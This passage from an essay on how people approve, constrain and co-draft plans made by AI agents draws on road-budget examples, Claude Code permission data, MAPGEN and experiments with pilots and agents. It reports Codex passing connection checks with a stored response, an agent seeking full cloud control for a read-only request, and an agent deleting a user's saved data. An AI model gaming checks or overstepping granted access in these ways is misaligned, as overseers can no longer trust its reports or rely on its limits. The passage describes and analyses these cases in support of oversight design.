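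Vetoes are also easier to set up than limits written in advance. A cap on one number can be written in one sentence, but a plan has many features, and the approver would need to decide what to permit for each. Mylovanov quotes Justice Byron White, who defended Congress's veto over government agencies in a 1983 dissent. White argued that without the veto, Congress would have to write laws that covered "endless special circumstances" or hand its lawmaking power to others.

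### When a cap blocks a good plan

In the earlier example, the planner favours 60 and the approver knows her own ideal, which is 30 when the city adopts its cap of 40. If a company then announced a new port and her ideal rose to 55, she would get 60 with only a veto, which is 5 points too high. The cap would keep the share at 40, 15 points too low, even though she and the planner would both prefer 60 to 40.

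| Her ideal | Veto only | Cap of 40, with no checking | Cap of 40 and a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 (10 points away) | 40 (20 away) | 30 (10 away) |
| 30 | 50 (20 away) | 40 (10 away) | 40 (10 away) |
| 45 | 60 (15 away) | 40 (5 away) | 40 (5 away) |
| 55 | 60 (5 away) | 40 (15 away) | 40 (15 away) |

Adding the cap to her veto helps her if her ideal is between 25 and 50 and hurts her if it is higher. Below 25, the cap is too loose to matter, and she depends on the veto. If her ideal could only be 30 or 55, the cap would bring the outcome 10 points closer to it at 30 and move the outcome 10 points further away at 55, so she should want the cap if 30 is more likely.

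### Meeting the wording and missing the purpose

A constraint covers only what its author foresaw and can measure. The city's cap applies to whatever counts as a new road, so a planner that counts road widening as repair can report spending 40 per cent on new roads while spending more. The cap also doesn't stop the planner from choosing poor sites or expensive contractors.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, five research tasks adapted from real problems in autonomous-agent workflows. In one task, the agent made no live request to an outside service, and its connection checks passed only because they reused a stored response. This work would have satisfied a rule that all connection checks must pass, although nobody knew whether the connection worked.

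Sun and colleagues also wrote 500 software changes that contradicted the written specification but passed every existing test. One change scores answers by similarity of meaning, although the specification requires an exact match. The researchers designed the changes to pass, so the results show what tests can miss but not how often agents exploit these gaps.

Rules about types of action can fail in a similar way. Anthropic describes an agent that someone at the company asked to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. A rule that let the agent assign roles would have allowed this. The company's classifier stopped it by comparing the role with the request, which required a judgment about purpose.

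An approver can write constraints closer to her purpose, as environmental agencies must when they state a project's purpose, but these are harder to check. A computer can verify that a share is below 40 more easily than it can verify that a budget "does not neglect repairs". If an AI system judges whether repairs are neglected, it may make the same mistakes as the planner.

### Rules written by the person being interrupted

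In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands, according to Anthropic. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent had rules nearly as broad, such as one allowing any command that starts Python. A Python program can delete files, send data elsewhere and launch other programs.

Anthropic does not say whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one if the figures cover all users, and about half did if they cover only rule-writers. Either way, many of these rules barely limit the agent. Anthropic also reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the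 checks bypassed.

Some of these users may have had good reasons. A programmer working in a disposable test environment, for example, loses little if the agent deletes everything in it. The figures also don't show where people used their rules or whether any harm followed.

Still, the person answering the prompts has an incentive to write a broad rule. In delegation theory, the principal sets limits by weighing the agent's knowledge against the conflict of interests, but a user in the middle of a project may mainly want the prompts to stop, and a broader rule means fewer of them. Many users approve nearly every prompt anyway, so they may also feel that they are giving up very little.

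She may not bear most of the risk either. Suppose a broad rule saves her 10 minutes a day, or about 40 hours a year, but adds a 1 per cent annual chance of an accident that would create 5,000 hours of extra work for the company. The expected extra work is 50 hours a year, so the company loses more time than it saves. But if only a tenth of that work would fall on her, her expected share is 5 hours a year, which is far less than the 40 she saves.

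This is a reason for somebody else to write the most important limits, preferably before the work begins. Auto mode, Anthropic's classifier-based setting, partly does this. While it is on, it ignores users' broadest pre-approvals, and it is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. An organisation can add its own prohibitions, which apply even if a user asks for the action. The user can still switch to another mode or run the command herself, but she has to make a deliberate choice about that action.

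A security team that never has to answer the prompts may make the opposite mistake and write rules so strict that programmers look for ways around them. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Whoever writes the limits therefore needs to be someone who doesn't answer the prompts but knows how often they interrupt people.

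### Settling unstated choices before work begins

Many limits are missing because nobody noticed there was a choice to make. Sun and colleagues tested a way to find such choices, which they call ambiguity review. Before work starts, a reviewing system looks for decisions that could substantially affect the work but that neither the user's request nor the plan settles. In one of their Codex tasks, the plan named two measures of success, accuracy and recall, but did not rank them. The reviewing system found the omission and asked the user, who chose accuracy. Without the review, Codex did not raise the question.

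A similar review later checks whether a change to the plan needs the user's approval, and another checks whether the evidence supports the final result. The reviews exposed the main problem in each of the five tasks, while Codex working alone disclosed none of these problems. But the researchers chose the tasks because they contained known problems, and only the task about accuracy and recall tested a review of the plan. The cases do not show how often such reviews would lead to pointless questions.

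A larger test suggests that AI systems still miss many unstated choices. Sun and colleagues removed 484 conditions from the specifications of 100 software projects and asked eight models to identify what was missing. Unaided, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.49, where 1 would mean finding every missing condition and reporting no false ones. A tool that organised the evidence raised the best score to 0.56. The gaps may be harder to find for a reviewer who has only a request and a plan, because the models could compare each specification with finished code.

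In an ambiguity review for the road budget, one question might be whether widening counts as new construction. The approver would do better to answer this before the planner drafts anything. The planner shouldn't be the only one looking for these questions, because it may benefit from leaving some open. The approver also can't answer hundreds of them. One way to choose among them, which Sun and colleagues did not test, is to outline the plan under each possible answer and ask her only when the outlines differ in ways that matter to her.

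### Approval for the exceptions

Limits and approval can work together if the limits determine which decisions reach the approver. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the term "delegation envelope" for the actions an AI agent may take without asking. In their example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must use current company policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. International travel or a larger fare increase requires approval.

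Armesto and Kolb also want the agent to ask about fares close to the cap. An agent with a strict limit of 200 might book a flight with a night in an airport for 195 extra when a direct flight costs 205 extra. The traveller would probably approve the additional 10 if asked. Armesto and Kolb present a framework, not an experiment, and both are executives at a company that builds such systems. They acknowledge that detailed limits can make a system unusable or move the work to the people who review them.

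Some actions may need approval even when they fall within an agent's limits, because outsiders cannot see what the agent is allowed to do. Mylovanov describes a 1982 case in which a member of an American engineers' society issued an unofficial opinion that a company's product was unsafe. A competitor used the opinion to discourage sales, and the company went out of business. The US Supreme Court held the society liable because the member had appeared to act with its authority. The society then required opinions to be approved by someone who had not helped prepare them. A firm whose AI agent writes to customers might face a similar claim, though courts would have to decide how far the principle extends to software.

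The city could combine the two methods by letting the planner submit a budget of up to 40 per cent and then ask separately to exceed the cap. If the approver refuses the request, the accepted budget of 40 stands, so she no longer risks falling back to 10. If her ideal is 30, she refuses any increase. If the new port has raised her ideal to 55, she accepts 60 and ends up 5 points from it instead of 15.

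This arrangement depends on her checking the requests properly, but she has fewer to check than if every plan needed the same attention. The planner should have to state what has changed since the city set the cap, and somebody else should verify it. Each exception should expire with the budget it applies to, because otherwise 60 becomes the fallback for the following year.

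## People and machines planning together

An approver can also help draft the plan. In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a computer both add to a plan and change it as it develops. The idea predates language models. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Rochester built TRAINS and TRIPS, two systems that let people work out transport plans in conversation with a computer.

An approver who can only accept or refuse can have more influence when planning proceeds in small steps. Suppose the city builds its road budget from projects of 10 percentage points each, starting from the fallback of 10 per cent. She can accept two projects and refuse the rest, which leaves the budget at her ideal of 30 per cent. She could do much the same by striking projects from a finished plan. But the planner can still get 50 per cent by submitting four projects together, so the approver also needs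 some control over how much of the plan each decision covers.

### Planning a day on Mars

NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on Mars in January 2004. Staff on Earth used a program called MAPGEN to write the new plan each rover needed every day. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by MAPGEN's developers Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes how people used the program and what went wrong.

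In the original mission schedule, staff had 19.5 hours to prepare each day's commands. They first studied the latest data to learn the rover's condition and surroundings. Scientists then requested observations for the next day. They deliberately asked for more than the rover could do, so that none of its capacity went to waste. They could attach conditions to their requests, such as spacing measurements of atmospheric haze at least 30 minutes apart. An operator called the tactical activity planner combined these requests with the engineers' and used MAPGEN to turn them into a detailed schedule.

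The software added any supporting activities that the requests needed and enforced the safety rules, such as the ban on moving the rover's arm while it was driving. If the operator dragged an activity to a new time, the software kept it within the limits set by the rules and shifted other activities to fit. She could also take an activity out of the plan and keep it in a holding area, called the hopper, in case there was room for it later. She presented the finished plan at a meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and could accept it as it was or with small changes. Staff then translated it into commands and sent them to the rover.

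MAPGEN could also draft an entire plan by itself. These plans fitted in nearly as many observations as possible, but operators rarely used the function. They found the plans hard to explain at the approval meeting, and the plans did not reflect preferences that nobody had written into the software. Operators instead asked MAPGEN to insert a few chosen requests at a time, or to place a single activity near a time they picked. They could follow the plan as it grew and had a complete plan ready at almost any moment. If an addition looked wrong, they could drop it and still have a usable plan.

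In the road budget, the approver's difficulty was that the planner might choose the size of the steps, but with MAPGEN the operator chose it. Building a plan in pieces can also lead to a worse plan, though. Suppose a rover has 10 units of energy left. A panorama uses 6 units and is worth 6 to the scientists, while two spectrometer readings use 5 units each and are worth 5 each. An operator who adds the panorama first has too little energy left for either reading, so her plan is worth 6. A search over all three requests would have found the two readings, worth 10. To switch to that plan, she would need to know what to remove, and Bresina and colleagues list this among the questions that MAPGEN should have been able to answer.

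The clearest lesson, in their view, was that the software needed to give better explanations. When it could not fit an activity into the plan, its explanation could include hundreds of constraints. Operators found these explanations useful when editing the scientists' conditions, but during planning only the developers used them. The developers later found ways to make the explanations about ten times shorter, but that could still leave an operator with dozens of constraints to read before a deadline. Without a usable explanation, an operator cannot tell whether to give up on the activity or make room for it.

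Scientists also had no good way to express preferences. They could require three images of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing. Operators wanted to lock part of a plan while the software rearranged the rest, but MAPGEN did not allow this. It did try to keep activities close to where operators had put them, which gave some of the same benefit.

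Bresina (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, reports that staff were still using MAPGEN after more than two years and that lessons from it influenced the planning system for a later rover. The staff evidently found it worth keeping. But the developers' account does not compare the joint plans with plans that people made by hand, so readers cannot tell from it how much better the joint plans were.

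### Drafting a route or receiving one

Engineers often keep a person involved to handle situations a system's designers did not foresee. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call this the typical "safety valve". An experiment they published in 1994 shows how software design can weaken this safeguard. It is also the closest early test of whether it matters if the person or the software drafts first.

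Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute four flights around bad weather. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program. In the first, pilots sketched routes on a map and the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. The second also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The third added a suggested route that appeared before the pilot had asked for anything.

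The researchers chose the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the software would handle it badly. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow and merge. A western route was safer. The second version also suggested the eastern route to pilots who asked for no turbulence and no rain, but it suggested the western route to those who would accept a little of each.

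| Pilots out of 10 | Sketched every route | Could also request a route | Saw a suggestion at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight: chose the software's route, which was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Third flight: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Third flight: worked out more than one kind of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth flight: chose a route like the software's | 5 | 5 | 7 |

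Nine of the ten pilots who saw a suggestion at the start of the third flight worked out an alternative instead of accepting it blindly. Several of them drew the western route, noticed that the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes late in the flight, and rejected the route for that one fault. They then fell back on the suggested eastern route because they had no other plan, without asking what would happen on it if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen.

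Sketching made pilots look more closely. On the first flight, the ten pilots who sketched had to choose each leg of the route themselves, so they zoomed in and saw how close it would pass to the storm. Six of them took a wider detour. Of the other 20 pilots, 18 looked at the software's route on the national map and decided it was fine.

But pilots who sketched also missed better routes. On the second flight, four of the ten went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel than going north. Three of the pilots who sketched had never looked at the wind map. Nineteen of the 20 pilots who had the software's help went north. On the third flight, one pilot sketched a route around the entire storm system that used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route, and another drew the dangerous eastern route without the computer suggesting it.

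Layton and colleagues give no significance test for the difference between one pilot in ten and four in ten. If the designs had no effect, groups this small would still differ by at least three pilots about 30 per cent of the time. The difference on the first flight is much more convincing, because it would arise by chance less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but every route pilots chose on that flight was acceptable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a computer's draft changes what experts choose, as analysts who worked with a one-sided AI agent also found, but weaker evidence that it leads them into bad plans.

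It also provides little evidence about how the timing of the software's suggestion affects pilots' choices. Pilots who could request a route made much the same choices as those who received one without asking, and some requested it almost immediately. None of the three versions required pilots to finish their own route before seeing the software's. An organisation that wants its approvers to draft first would have to test that arrangement itself.

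Layton and colleagues suggest that the software could instead display the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to compare them. They did not test this idea, and they warn that pilots might consider only the displayed routes, a risk with any list of options.

The fourth flight showed why the pilots needed to be able to draw their own routes. A third of them went south of an isolated storm rather than north because they thought the extra distance from it was worth about 2 per cent more fuel and three more minutes. Others disagreed, and there was no objectively right answer for the software to find.

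### Editing an agent's plan and watching it work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a more recent experiment that separates editing the plan from overseeing the steps. The researchers recruited 347 people online to complete six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a repair and setting alarms, with an AI agent in a simulated environment. The analysis covers 248 participants and excludes those who failed attention checks and a few others. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, and drafted correct plans for three tasks and flawed plans for the other three.

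The researchers randomly decided whether each person could edit the plans and whether they could check and correct each step as the agent carried it out. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split a step in two 126 times. Of the 124 who could check and correct steps, 114 corrected at least one. They chose the right action themselves 445 times and told the agent what was wrong 254 times.

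The table shows the share of tasks that ended correctly, averaged from the results for the individual tasks.

| What the person could do | Tasks with correct plans | Tasks with flawed plans | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither edit nor oversee | 66% | 41% | 54% |
| Oversee the steps | 68% | 38% | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 57% | 37% | 47% |
| Edit the plan and oversee the steps | 65% | 47% | 56% |

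People did best when they could both edit the plan and oversee the agent's steps, and worst when they could edit the plan but not oversee the steps. The overall differences were not statistically significant, so this ranking may be due to chance. If it is real, overseeing the steps may have let people repair damage they had done to the plan. Among people who could oversee the steps, editing raised success by about 9 points when the plan was flawed and lowered it by about 3 points when the plan was correct. At those rates, editing raises overall success only if more than about a quarter of the plans are flawed.

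The alarm task shows the harm most clearly. The agent's plan was correct, and the agent succeeded 95 per cent of the time without any help from the user. When people could edit the plan and the agent then carried it out alone, success fell to 75 per cent. In the currency task, by contrast, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept that plan completed the task. People who were allowed to edit it could fix the mistake, but only 10 to 13 per cent of them got a correct result.

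Editing also lowered the plans' average quality rating, from 3.8 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 3.7. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the users, because the three correct plans started with the top rating and no edit could improve them. The rating also penalised plans that did not follow the format the agent needed, which most users had only just learned. But He and colleagues excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, so the figures may understate the harm.

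Most users did not recognise a bad plan. Among those who could not edit, between 79 and 97 per cent said they trusted each of the three flawed plans to produce the right result. People who could edit were not significantly better at telling which of those plans to trust, though He and colleagues had expected editing to make them more critical, much as looking for errors in a program might.

Overseeing individual steps helped most when people could see a mistake in the result. In one task, the user wanted a trip to Japan that included a visit to the deer park in Nara on 4 October. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, letting them check the steps raised success from 6 to 23 per cent. They could compare the itinerary with the request, but most still failed to get the right result.

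### What the person needs to know

The people in that experiment worked on invented tasks, so they knew little that the agent did not. Real users often know much more. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions. The analysis also examined what users brought to the work.

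One of Anthropic's models rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, which could be quite different from programming skill. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she told the agent exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts had to enforce. Another classifier judged whether the user had achieved their goal, and Anthropic counted a success as verified only if there was also firm evidence of it, such as passing tests.

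| | Novices | Users with intermediate expertise or more |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that ended in verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| Sessions that ended in at least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Troubled sessions that failed without producing any code | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions of the same kind and estimated value, in the same month and on the same subject. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so an approver may need only a working knowledge of the subject to contribute usefully. A software background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, and everyone else 29 per cent.

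Experts got these results without doing more of the work themselves. Each of their prompts set off about 12 agent actions, compared with about five for a novice's. This is consistent with the division of labour MAPGEN's operators settled on, in which people chose what to include and the software worked out how to fit it in.

However, Anthropic used its own models to classify the sessions, and they rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. The agent has less reason to correct the user when a session goes well, so success itself may make the user look more expert. Some of the evidence for success was users saying they had what they wanted, which experts may do more often. Anthropic could not observe whether anyone later used the code.

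Experience with AI tools seems to be different from knowledge of the subject. In an experiment by He and colleagues, people with more experience of AI assistants trusted the agent more and saw less risk in using it, but their results were no better, and they were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had completed a task correctly.

A person's knowledge also helps only if she is asked the right question. Sun and colleagues tested whether AI monitors could find such questions in 100 real coding sessions where the user had later objected to a decision the agent had made alone. In one example, the agent deleted saved data while cleaning up, although the user might have needed it. The monitors saw only what had happened before the objection. None of the eight models scored above 0.52 at identifying the decision the user should have checked, where 1 is a perfect score. An agent that relies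 on such a monitor to decide when to consult its user will miss many of the choices she would have wanted to make.

### What taking part costs

He and colleagues expected their experiment to take half an hour, and paid people who both edited plans and oversaw steps for an extra ten minutes. The success rate rose from 54 to 56 per cent. Even if that small gain is real, it works out at more than an hour of extra work for each additional task done correctly. Editing also made people report more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

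That would be a poor use of time when setting an alarm but a very good one when planning a rover's day, where a single mistake could waste hours of observation or damage the machine. The time required also depends on which part of the work people take on. Scientists gave MAPGEN goals and conditions that it could not have obtained otherwise, and pilots contributed their doubts about the forecast and judged how much fuel an extra margin of safety was worth. Users who checked the Japanese itinerary needed only the request and the result. People did less well when they searched through many possible routes by hand or rewrote correct steps, which are also the slowest ways to take part.

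If a person needs 20 minutes to rework a draft but only five to give the planner a goal, a local fact and an order of priorities, she can contribute to four plans in the time it takes to edit one. She would still need time to check that the planner had used what she told it. For the road budget, she might tell the planner that she wants 30 per cent for new roads and that one of the proposed sites floods every spring, then look for both points in the draft. If she waits for a finished budget, she may find the flood-prone site in a contract that the rest of the plan depends on.
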